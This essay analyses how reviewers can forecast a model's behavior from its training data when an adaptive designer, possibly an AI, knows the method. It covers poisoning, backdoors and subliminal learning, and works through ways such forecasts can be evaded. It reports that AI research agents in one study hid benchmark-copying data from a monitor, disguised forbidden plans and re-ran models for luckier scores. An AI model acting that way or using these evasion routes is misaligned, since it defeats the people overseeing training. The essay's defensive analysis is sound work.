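# Forecasting a Model's Behavior from Its Training Data When the Data's Designer Knows the Method

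## The forecasting problem and a data designer who knows the method

Forecasting a model's behavior from its training data means predicting, before training, how the model will act afterwards, such as whether it will refuse dangerous requests, flatter its users, or write insecure code. The usual way to find out is to train the model and test it. This requires a full training run, and the tests may not include the question that would have revealed a bad behavior. A reviewer who could judge the data beforehand could avoid a bad run, and would have evidence about the model that doesn't depend on thinking of the right question.

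*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task as building an estimator that takes a dataset and a model before training, and returns the probability of unwanted behavior after the model is trained on that dataset. Such tools have had some success on data that nobody chose with the tool in mind. But someone always chooses the data, and a person who knows how the tool works can keep changing the dataset until the tool forecasts a low probability of unwanted behavior. The tool's record on ordinary data is then poor evidence that this forecast is accurate.

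The forecaster is the reviewer and its tools. The data designer is whoever writes, selects or orders the training data, which may be a person, an AI system or an automated process. The target run is the full training run whose outcome the forecaster is trying to predict. An adaptive designer knows the forecasting method and chooses data with it in mind.

### How data becomes behavior

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes them in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text in those examples. It then moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

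θ_new = θ − η ∇ℓ(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and ℓ for the loss. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. A large training run repeats this step, called gradient descent, many thousands of times. The formula has no term for honesty, flattery or anything else a reviewer cares about. Behavior results from the accumulated steps, so it is hard to predict from the data.

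Developers usually pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, more deliberately chosen dataset. In instruction fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good response, and the model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organizations often collect these examples from crowdworkers or open-source contributors and have trouble vetting them.

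That leaves room for data poisoning, which means placing examples in the training data to give the model a behavior its owner does not want. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can do well on every test that lacks the trigger. Later training does not reliably remove the backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors from poisoned pretraining data survived a sequence of later training stages on clean data.

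The same data does not always give the same model, either. A training run generates its random choices from a number called the seed, which matters mainly because it determines the order of the training batches and the initial values of the parameters (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025). In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on one dataset with identical settings had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, the widest gap in the experiment. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one recipe on a much larger model, with only the seed changed. The rate at which the model failed to give the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, but the measured share of Greek in its reasoning, which the recipe was meant to produce, was 100% in all three runs. A forecaster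 therefore has to know whether the behavior it is predicting follows from the data almost regardless of the seed.

The most direct way to forecast is a proxy run, a smaller or cheaper training run made to learn what the target run would do. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, write that data teams at frontier AI companies do this routinely when they choose pretraining data. The practice is more fragile than its popularity suggests. They trained small models on two versions of one dataset, and a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version looked better. Their explanation starts from a single training step. If ℓ_val is the loss on some separate test data, one step changes it by approximately

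Δℓ_val ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

The first term measures whether the training data and the test data push the parameters in the same direction. The second depends on H, the curvature of the test loss, and grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary learning rates it can outweigh the first and reverse the ranking. At a very small learning rate, the second term nearly vanishes. Across 23 candidate datasets, the ranking from small models trained this way closely matched the ranking from larger, carefully tuned models, with a rank correlation above 0.95. This result is impressive, but it forecasts overall loss rather than any particular behavior, and nobody had designed the datasets to mislead a small model.

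### When the data designer is an AI system

Older work on poisoning mostly assumes an outsider who slips bad examples into a dataset that somebody else is collecting. But the data's designer may now be an AI system working for the developer. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes language models to reduce safety failures with minimal human intervention. A fuller case came in August 2026 with *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a report from the AI company Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards).

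Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the current leaderboard, proposed a method and its training data, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received a score from a separate evaluator, and began again. The agents produced 1,601 methods. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score, depending on the problem.

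A later experiment in the report comes closer to the forecaster's situation, because an AI system designed the training data for a somewhat more capable one without help. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the rules allowed it only to create training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

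These agents were trying to make models safer and mostly followed the rules, but a monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In ten of them the agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark while trying to keep the monitor from noticing, and in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by describing it as something else. None of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models. The numbers are small, but the behavior matters to a forecaster because some of the data came from a designer that was taking its reviewer into account.

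### The game

Researchers on poisoning often write their problem as a game. In the version of Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, a victim gathers clean data, an attacker flips some of the labels, and the victim trains a classifier on the result. The attacker wins if the classifier puts one chosen test item in the class the attacker wanted. Forecasting adds a move before training:

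1. The forecaster settles on a method F and on the set of datasets that the designer may submit.
2. The designer submits a dataset D from that set.
3. The forecaster outputs F(D), which is either "pass" or "refuse".
4. If D passes, the target run trains on it with random choices r, and the trained model has behavior B(D, r).

B(D, r) can be any measured quantity, such as the share of test requests on which the model does the harmful thing. The designer wins if D passes and B(D, r) exceeds an agreed threshold. Because r is random, the same dataset can produce results on either side of that threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the Llama model above would count as harmful under one seed and acceptable under another. We can therefore call D harmful if B(D, r) exceeds the threshold with more than some stated probability over r.

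The forecaster could get a nearly perfect F by carrying out the whole target run in isolation several times and measuring B directly. But it would then have done all the computation the forecast was meant to avoid, and it would still have to know what to measure. Every interesting F takes less computation than the run it forecasts, so it leaves something out, and an adaptive designer will look for ways to cause harm through what it leaves out.

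F may also use secret random choices, such as the seed of a proxy run. The miss probability of a fixed harmful dataset is the chance, over those choices, that it passes. If F uses no randomness, the miss probability of each harmful dataset is either 0 or 1.

### Accuracy, soundness and false alarms

There are two quite different things one could mean by a good forecast. Average-case accuracy is the probability that F is right about a dataset drawn at random from some ordinary supply, such as the datasets a company's engineers wrote last year. Soundness is a statement about every dataset the designer might submit. A forecast is sound at level δ if

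Pr[F passes D] ≤ δ for every harmful D in the allowed set,

where the probability runs over the forecaster's secret choices. Accuracy averages over datasets, and soundness looks at the worst one.

High accuracy implies very little about soundness. Suppose one ordinary dataset in a thousand has some odd property, and F passes every harmful dataset that has it. F's accuracy on ordinary datasets can still be 99.9%, but an adaptive designer will submit only harmful datasets with that property, and F will pass them all.

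Testing will not easily reveal the difference. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses against inputs built to fool a classifier, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost always look the same as one that never fails. According to the guide, a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average. Random sampling doesn't work for the worst case, because an opponent searches for failures instead of choosing inputs at random.

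Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster that refuses every dataset is sound with δ = 0 because it never passes a harmful one, but it is useless because no one can train anything. Each harmless dataset it refuses is a false alarm. A forecaster that passes everything raises no false alarms, and if one ordinary dataset in a hundred is harmful, it is also 99% accurate. A forecaster can therefore have high accuracy without catching any harmful datasets.

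A useful claim therefore has to include the value of δ, the set of datasets over which it holds, and the rate of false alarms. Misses have to be measured in the worst case, but it seems fair to average false alarms over ordinary data, since honest designers are not trying to have their work refused.

### What the designer knows

Soundness over all possible data, against a designer with unlimited knowledge, may be impossible. A claim can still be useful if it states what it assumes about the opponent. Security researchers call such a statement a threat model, and Carlini and colleagues divide it into the opponent's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a security claim is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. In the forecasting game, the designer's goal is always to get harmful data past the forecaster, but the designer's knowledge and control vary.

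| What the designer knows | What that allows | What the forecaster can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the forecast | Submitting data without regard to F | Average-case accuracy, if the data resembles ordinary data |
| The method | Running a copy of F privately before submitting | Secret random choices |
| The method and past verdicts | Learning from each refusal, and perhaps inferring the secrets | Secrets drawn afresh for every submission |
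| The secrets too | Computing the exact verdict in advance | Only a method that has no misses in the allowed set |

The step from the top row to the second matters most. If no part of F is secret, a designer who knows the method can compute every verdict on their own, so past verdicts give them no new information. In the bottom row, randomness no longer protects a forecaster with a 1% miss probability, because the designer can see in advance which datasets fall in that 1%.

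The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by how much the attacker knows. A "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about the system, a "white-box" attacker knows everything about it, and a "gray-box" attacker is somewhere in between. Adaptive attacks fall in the white-box category. NIST acknowledges that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but says the purpose of assuming it is to test a system against the worst case.

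### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptography has a settled answer to the old question of which row to plan for. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form as the requirement that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and that its users should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system".

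The principle allows a forecaster to keep its method secret, but the forecaster should not rely on that secrecy. Secrecy may well stop some designers, but nobody can say for how long, and a leak would force the forecaster to find a new method rather than just change a key. Assuming that the designer knows the method is hardly pessimistic when the designer is an AI. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues worked from a survey of published research and could search the web, so such a designer can read about a forecasting method that appears in a paper.

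Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning and set two conditions on anything a defender keeps secret. It must be easy to replace, and an opponent who queries the system must not be able to extract it. New random numbers drawn each time meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output of a model does not, since anyone can calculate the vector by comparing the observed output with the expected one. By that standard, the seed of a proxy run is a good secret if the forecaster draws it after the designer has submitted. A private list of warning signs reused for every submission is a bad secret because each verdict reveals some of the list.

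Cryptographers can often prove that a system is secure under certain conditions. NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most defenses are used because they appear to work. So a forecaster can take Kerckhoffs's principle as a standard, but there is no guarantee that any forecasting method meets it.

### What the designer controls

In ordinary data poisoning, the designer controls a share of the examples and the rest are clean. Even a small share can be enough to change a model's prediction. Gupta and colleagues found a handwritten 0 that a linear classifier could classify as a 4 after a change to the labels of just two training images out of thousands. Limits on the share still help a forecaster, because a proof can be stated in terms of them.

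When an automated researcher writes the whole dataset, there are no honest examples to dilute the harmful ones or to compare them with.

Other designers can only select examples from a pool that someone else has checked. That still leaves about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten examples from a pool of a thousand, and checking each example separately does not cover their combined effects. A designer who controls only the order arranges a fixed set of examples. Twenty batches can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and because training proceeds step by step, each arrangement can lead to a different model.

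Finally, the designer may also control the random seed, r. NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control of the source code, with the random number generator as an example. A designer who controls the generator can search for the r that makes B(D, r) worst. For the recipe whose failures ranged from 3% to 41%, this could move the failure rate from one end of that range to the other without any change to the data. A forecaster who examined only D would miss the designer's choice of r.

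A designer can have several of these kinds of control at once, and each combination changes the set of cases in which a forecast has to be sound. A method that is sound against a designer who controls 1% of the examples may be useless against one who controls their order.

### Five hundred candidates

Suppose a forecaster misses 1% of harmful datasets, and suppose the misses are independent of one another. A designer with a single harmful dataset has one chance in a hundred. A designer who tries 500 of them gets at least one through with probability

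1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or about 99.3%. On average five of the 500 pass, and the odds are better than even by the 69th attempt. To bring the chance of any miss in 500 attempts back down to 1%, the forecaster would need a miss rate of about one in 50,000.

Five hundred is a modest number of methods to score. In the Anthropic experiments, a team of five agents scored roughly 150 methods on one problem in at most two days. At that pace, 500 would take about a week. At the report's figure of about $4 an hour per agent, model fees would be a little over $3,000, not including the cost of the GPUs.

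The calculation treats the attempts as independent, which is a simplification, and dropping it can help either side. If the candidates are near copies of each other, a forecaster with a fixed method who refuses one will tend to refuse the rest, so 500 attempts are worth far fewer independent ones. The calculation also assumes that the designer learns nothing from a refusal. A designer who does learn can steer toward the gaps in the method and may need far fewer than 500 attempts.

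The designer's chance of success also depends on whether the attempts can be made privately. If the method has no secrets, the designer can make all 500 attempts privately and submit only the one that succeeds. The forecaster then sees one submission with a good forecast and no sign of the other 499. If the verdict depends on secret choices made after submission, the designer has to submit every attempt, so the forecaster can count them. A limit of three attempts would then hold the designer's chance to about 3%.

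None of this requires a designer who intends harm. Suppose the designer just needs a dataset that passes, and revises after each rejection until one does. Suppose also that the forecaster misses 1% of harmful datasets and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. If a tenth of the designer's candidates are harmful, the forecaster works well, and the first to pass is harmful only about once in 900 times. But if a flaw in nearly everything the designer writes makes 99% of the candidates harmful, the first to pass is harmful about half the time, because the designer unknowingly keeps submitting harmful datasets until the forecaster misses one or a rare harmless one passes.

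Many forecasting tools give a score instead of a verdict, and with a score, the effect appears even when no candidate is better than another. If 500 equally harmful datasets have scores that differ only by normally distributed random error, the best-looking one will on average seem about three standard deviations safer than it is. Chen and colleagues warn that the score of a winning method in their own results is "biased upwards" because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, an agent ran the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, and one of those re-runs was the only cheating attempt to reach the top three of a leaderboard.

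The gains in that study were not just a product of selection, since on all ten problems the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the agents had been optimizing for three to five benchmarks at once, chosen to differ from each other. When they optimized for only one, the result did not generalize. In a write-up of earlier experiments, Anthropic had already said that finding metrics agents can optimize without overfitting was part of the main bottleneck. A forecast that is the designer's only target is open to the same overfitting as a single benchmark.

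## How present methods forecast behavior from training data

A training dataset is usually too large to judge one example at a time, so a forecaster first reduces it to something smaller. This may be an average of the model's internal responses to the data, a list of concepts, a sum of gradients, or a small trained model. The forecast then depends only on the reduced version.

### Averaging the model's activations

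When a language model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are the model's activations, and the list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Wang, Xu and colleagues, who defined the forecasting task, also proposed a method that needs no training at all. It takes the base model, the candidate dataset and a set of test questions. The model reads each of the n training examples, and the method keeps the hidden state h at the last token, by which point the model has read the whole example. For each layer l it computes the average

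h̄_l = (1/n) (h_1,l + h_2,l + … + h_n,l)

The model then answers the test questions while the method adds a multiple of this average to its activations a_l at every layer:

ã_l = a_l + α h̄_l

The scaling coefficient α sets the strength of the push. A classifier Φ checks each answer for the unwanted behavior, and the forecast is the average result over the test questions x:

P = E[Φ(M(x; ã))]

Here M(x; ã) is the model's answer when its activations are altered. The hypothesis is that the average contains weak traces of whatever the data would teach, and that adding the average to the activations makes these traces strong enough to see.

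Much of the test data came from models told to love a particular subject, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan. These models wrote number sequences or short answers, and human and AI screeners removed anything that seemed related to the subject. Training on such data can still pass on the preference, an example of subliminal learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model, on each dataset and asked it for its favorite animal, leader or place. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the subject.

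| Subject | Before tuning | After tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The panda and UK forecasts are good, especially since a keyword search and a GPT-4o judge that knew about subliminal learning both found nothing. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses most of the effect, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction. Tuning on ordinary control data with no hidden preference cut New York's share even further, to 0.8%, so the fall probably comes from fine-tuning on this kind of data in general. Compared with the control, the New York data raised the share a little. The average seems to have reflected the hidden preference but missed a much larger effect of the training itself.

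The forecast also depends on the choice of α. The main text reports the "best result" for α between 0 and 8. If "best" means closest to the tuned model's behavior, choosing α required knowing that behavior in advance. The appendix gives a more defensible rule, which is to use the largest α at which the model still writes coherent text. The safety results fit this second rule. For instruction data with no safety topics, tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%. The reported forecast was 52.1%, at α = 2, although α = 1 would have given a closer forecast of 46.9%. But the rule leaves little margin for error. With the Reagan data, raising α from 2 to 3 lowered the forecast from around 20% to somewhere between 0% and 12%, as the model's text became incoherent.

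There are two other reasons for caution. With instruction data that did include safety topics, subtracting the average (α = −1) raised the unsafe rate to 46.0%, more than the 43.25% from adding it. Subtracting a vector that simply pointed toward what the data teaches should not have this effect. The researchers also recorded a forecast as 0 if it differed from the base model's rate by less than a threshold, which makes the contrast between control data and biased data look clearer than it was.

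The method takes about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for tuning, and for Reagan even four examples were enough to show an upward trend. But every example in those datasets came from a model with the preference. If only one in twenty did, those examples would have a twentieth of the weight in the average, and Wang, Xu and colleagues leave such mixtures to future work. The screening made their datasets hard for readers to judge, but nobody had selected them to have a misleading average.

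Activations can also help forecast how training on one value affects others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on 49 separate values from Anthropic's constitution for its models, and measured how far each run changed the model's adherence to 66 values. Their forecast compares two values using the activations that go with responses for and against each one. The best version had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, against 0.05 for a comparison of the values' written descriptions. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated.) They calculated a ceiling of 0.89 for forecasts of this type. The activations come from generic examples that the base model writes, not from the training data, so any two datasets meant to teach honesty get the same forecast.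 The training data came from public preference datasets and a standard generation pipeline, and nobody had chosen it to mislead the forecast.

### Reading the concepts in preference data

Preference data consists of prompts, each with two responses, one marked as better. A common way to train on it is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. But the chosen responses may differ from the rejected ones in ways that nobody meant to reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, try to list those differences before training.

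They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a recognizable concept, such as refusals or religious texts. The dictionary here had about 65,000 features, and the method sorts them into 814 clusters of features that tend to occur together. For each preference pair i and feature cluster m, it computes a score

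u_i,m = (features of m active in the chosen response − features of m active in the rejected one) / (features in m)

A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of a response's tokens. The method also sorts the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts in their responses, ignoring which response was chosen. For each group k and cluster m it then calculates

Δ_k,m = (average of u_i,m inside group k) − (average of u_i,m outside it)

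A large positive value means the data rewards concept m in group k more than elsewhere. The method keeps only effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data. It outputs a ranked list of hypotheses about what DPO will strengthen or weaken, with a language model's description of each group and links to the examples responsible.

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs. Bhalla and colleagues compared the predicted shift in each feature cluster with the shift in the model's responses after DPO. The R² was 0.9, meaning the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between clusters. A second version, which looks for effects tied to particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected a weaker result there because many of the prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data.

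The method is also good at finding problems that nobody would think to test for. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the work by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model whose flattery hardly changed overall but increased in response to pseudo-profound questions about physics. Another group of examples rewarded stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. More seriously, some chosen responses complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model was indeed worse at resisting jailbreaks.

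An R² of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of finding a harmful behavior, because the same dictionary measures both the data and the trained model, and a behavior with no matching feature is missing from both. The features accounted for 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci. The method also leaves out the roughly 13,000 pairs with the least feature activity, so it makes no forecast about them. Dolci's designers were trying to make a good model and weren't trying to hide anything from a sparse autoencoder.

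Bhalla and colleagues planted some traits in the data themselves. In one experiment, they altered about 5% of the examples so that the preferred responses mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions. They built a detector from separate examples of goblin talk and used it to test ways of stopping the model from learning the trait, several of which worked well. This shows that one can remove a known trait, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Goodfire says that its pipeline identified the goblin data, but a search for the word "goblin" would also have found it. A planted trait whose examples were chosen to leave the feature scores unchanged would be a much harder test.

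### Influence functions

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributes to a given behavior, and influence functions do this with calculus. Suppose training has found parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss L over the data. Now add an example z with a small weight ε. At the new minimum, the gradients must cancel:

∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0

Close to θ̂, the first term is approximately H(θ − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The parameters therefore move by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂). If f measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer, its change is approximately

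Δf ≈ −ε ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The gradient on the right gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns this push into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves gently. The gradient on the left converts that change into a change in behavior. To forecast the effect of a whole dataset, the forecaster adds up the results for all its examples.

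For example, a model could be a single number θ, with loss (θ − z)²/2 on a data point z. Training on 1, 2 and 3 sets θ to their mean, 2, and H is 1. The formula predicts that adding the number 6 with the same weight as each of the others (ε = 1/3) will raise θ by (1/3) × 4, or about 1.33. The mean actually rises by 1, to 3. The formula gets the direction right but overshoots, because one new number among four is not a small change.

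The derivation assumes that the change in the data is small, that training has reached a minimum, that H is invertible, and that retraining would lead to the same minimum. Large language models don't really satisfy any of these conditions. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, the loss is flat or curves downward in some directions, and different seeds lead to different parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods approximate it, often after adding a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible. Forecasting is harder still because there is no trained θ̂ before the target run, so the forecaster has to compute the gradients at the base model and assume that they will hold throughout the run.

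In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well a method called TRAK predicts the results of retraining. TRAK applies influence functions to a linearized version of the trained model. It gives each training example a fixed weight and predicts the loss on a test image by adding up the weights of the examples in the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues compared these predictions with the losses of models trained on random subsets of a dataset. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the rank correlation was about 0.21. They attribute the low figure partly to the estimation methods and partly to randomness in training that no estimate could predict.

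A correlation of 0.21 can still help an engineer find the examples that matter most, but it is weak grounds for approving a dataset as safe. The test also averages over random ImageNet subsets, none of them chosen to mislead TRAK, whereas a data designer chooses the data deliberately. A designer might also manipulate the attribution scores directly.

### Training a smaller model first

A proxy run avoids the approximations of the influence function, but it relies on data affecting small and large models alike.

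Small models can often predict how the choice of training data will affect a larger model's overall loss. In their main experiments, Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on ten different selections of data and compared their losses on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less computation than the 760-million-parameter reference, generally ranked the ten selections much as the reference did. The agreement could hold even when the small model's answers were no better than random guesses, because its loss still showed which data helped. With 370 times less computation, the small models' losses no longer matched the reference's well on two of the six test sets, both about answering factual questions.

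Wang, Wu and colleagues found that rankings matched closely at very small learning rates but less well at ordinary ones, where the rank correlation was below 0.75, and close to zero or negative for many individual types of text. The two studies may differ partly because some of the 23 datasets were close variants of each other, which are harder to rank than, say, Wikipedia and a general web crawl. Wang, Wu and colleagues also tuned the large model's training settings separately for each dataset, as a company would. Their largest target model had a billion parameters and saw each example only once, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning, where a model often sees the same examples several times. Neither study used data chosen to fool a small model.

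Loss is also a poor measure of behavior. *TuneAhead* (2026), a related method that needs less compute than a proxy run, predicts fine-tuning performance from dataset statistics and short probes. The paper warns against using it as a safety filter because it does not assess safety.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on behavior. It describes an automated search for small datasets that look ordinary but give a model one of eight unexpected behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. The search used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and produced 6,575 datasets. The researchers then trained five other models on each dataset. Of these datasets, 82% had the same effect on a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 72% had it on all five models. The share that had the effect on all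 five ranged from 85% for a nineteenth-century persona to 55% for advice on drunk driving. A dataset counted as having an effect if the behavior became significantly more common than in the untuned model, so these figures don't show whether results on a small model predict how strong the effect will be on another. Some effects did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training.

Unlike the other datasets in this section, these came from a search that favored data whose effects AI readers failed to predict. The search did not select for effects that proxy runs would miss. Even so, 84% of the datasets whose effects the readers predicted correctly affected all five other models, compared with only 53% of those where every reader failed. A single small model is therefore a less reliable guide to the effects that are hardest to predict by reading the data.

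The search kept only datasets that changed the small model, so it excluded harmful datasets that change only the large one. A proxy run would miss those datasets, which makes this the gap in the evidence that matters most to a forecaster. The 82% is the chance that a warning from the small model also applies to the large one. It doesn't measure how often the large model changes when the small one does not.

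### Two datasets with the same summary

All these methods can fail in the same way. Let S(D) be the summary a method computes from a dataset D, and suppose the forecast depends on D only through S(D). If S(D₁) = S(D₂), the two datasets get the same forecast. If training on D₁ gives a harmful model and training on D₂ a harmless one, that forecast is wrong for one of them. The forecaster can accept both datasets and miss the harmful one, or reject both and raise a false alarm about the harmless one. Analyzing the summaries more carefully won't help, because they are identical.

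Averages collide very easily. Describe each training example by two numbers from 1 to 3: how dangerous the request is, and how fully the response complies with it. Take two datasets with two examples each:

A = {(1, 1), (3, 3)}

B = {(1, 3), (3, 1)}

Datasets A and B have the same mean, (2, 2), but a model trained on A learns to refuse the mild request and comply with the dangerous one, while a model trained on B learns the opposite. If training fits a straight line to the points, with x as the request's danger and y as the model's compliance, A gives y = x and B gives y = 4 − x. For a new request with a danger of 3, the model trained on A complies fully and the model trained on B refuses. Someone forecasting from the mean alone can't tell which model training will produce.

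One could repair this by adding the product of the two numbers to the summary, since its average is 5 for A and 3 for B. Real hidden states may well contain combinations of this kind, and the prompt-specific version of the method of Bhalla and colleagues looks for just such a link between requests and responses. But each repair leaves other collisions. Influence functions, for example, can tell A from B but not A from

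C = {(2, 2), (3, 2)}

For a line that starts at zero and is trained with squared-error loss, the gradients of A and C have the same sum. The Hessian in the formula comes from the base model's earlier training, so it is also the same for both datasets, and the formula gives them the same forecast. But training to the minimum gives y = x for A and the flat line y = 2 for C. The first gradient step is the same for both, and the difference appears only in later steps, which the formula leaves out. For a proxy run, a collision is a pair of datasets that produce the same behavior in the small model but different behavior in the large one.

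If a summary is much smaller than the data, some different datasets must share the same summary. The average over every layer of a 14-billion-parameter model has around 200,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, it can take about 2^3,200,000 values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2^15,600,000 possible datasets of 10,000 examples with 100 tokens each, so many of them must share a summary. Most of these datasets are gibberish, and the count doesn't prove that a readable harmful dataset shares its summary with a harmless one, or that a designer could find such a pair. But the designer doesn't need an exact match, only a harmful dataset whose summary falls on the passing side of the threshold.

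The argument also depends on the designer knowing which summary the forecaster will compute. If the forecaster picks the summary at random after the designer has submitted the data, two datasets that have the same value for one summary may differ on another.

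## Data that passes on a trait without showing it

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested their forecasts on panda and Ronald Reagan datasets that rely on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that doesn't visibly express it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it again in *Nature* in 2026. Reading such data doesn't help a forecaster much, and a proxy run can miss the effect too.

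### Teachers, students and lists of numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment, which uses two copies of one model. The researchers give the first copy, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) stating that it loves cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune the second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favorite animal, it names the cat far more often than before.

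Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the data was computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behavior instead of a favorite animal. They also showed the data to language models, which could not work out the teacher's preference.

### Why the student follows the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate it in a convenient form. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same parameters θ₀, and the teacher's parameters then change by a small amount Δθ_T as it acquires the trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that says how the outputs in the training data respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs change by about J Δθ_T. One gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, moves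 the student by

δθ_S = η Jᵀ J Δθ_T

To see how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δθ_T · δθ_S = η ‖J Δθ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. It steps partly toward the teacher whenever the teacher's change has any effect on the outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step, the student's step also lowers the loss that produced the trait. The argument holds whatever the outputs are about, so it also covers lists of numbers.

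A model with two parameters shows how this happens. Let a be the strength of the model's preference for owls, and let the model output the number a + b. Both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, so the teacher outputs 1. When the student is trained to output 1 as well, gradient descent raises a and b equally until each is 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's preference for owls, although it was trained only on a number. If the student instead outputs b − a, the same training moves it to a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, which gives it an aversion to owls. In a real network, J depends on the starting parameters, which is why the theorem requires the teacher and student to start with the same ones.

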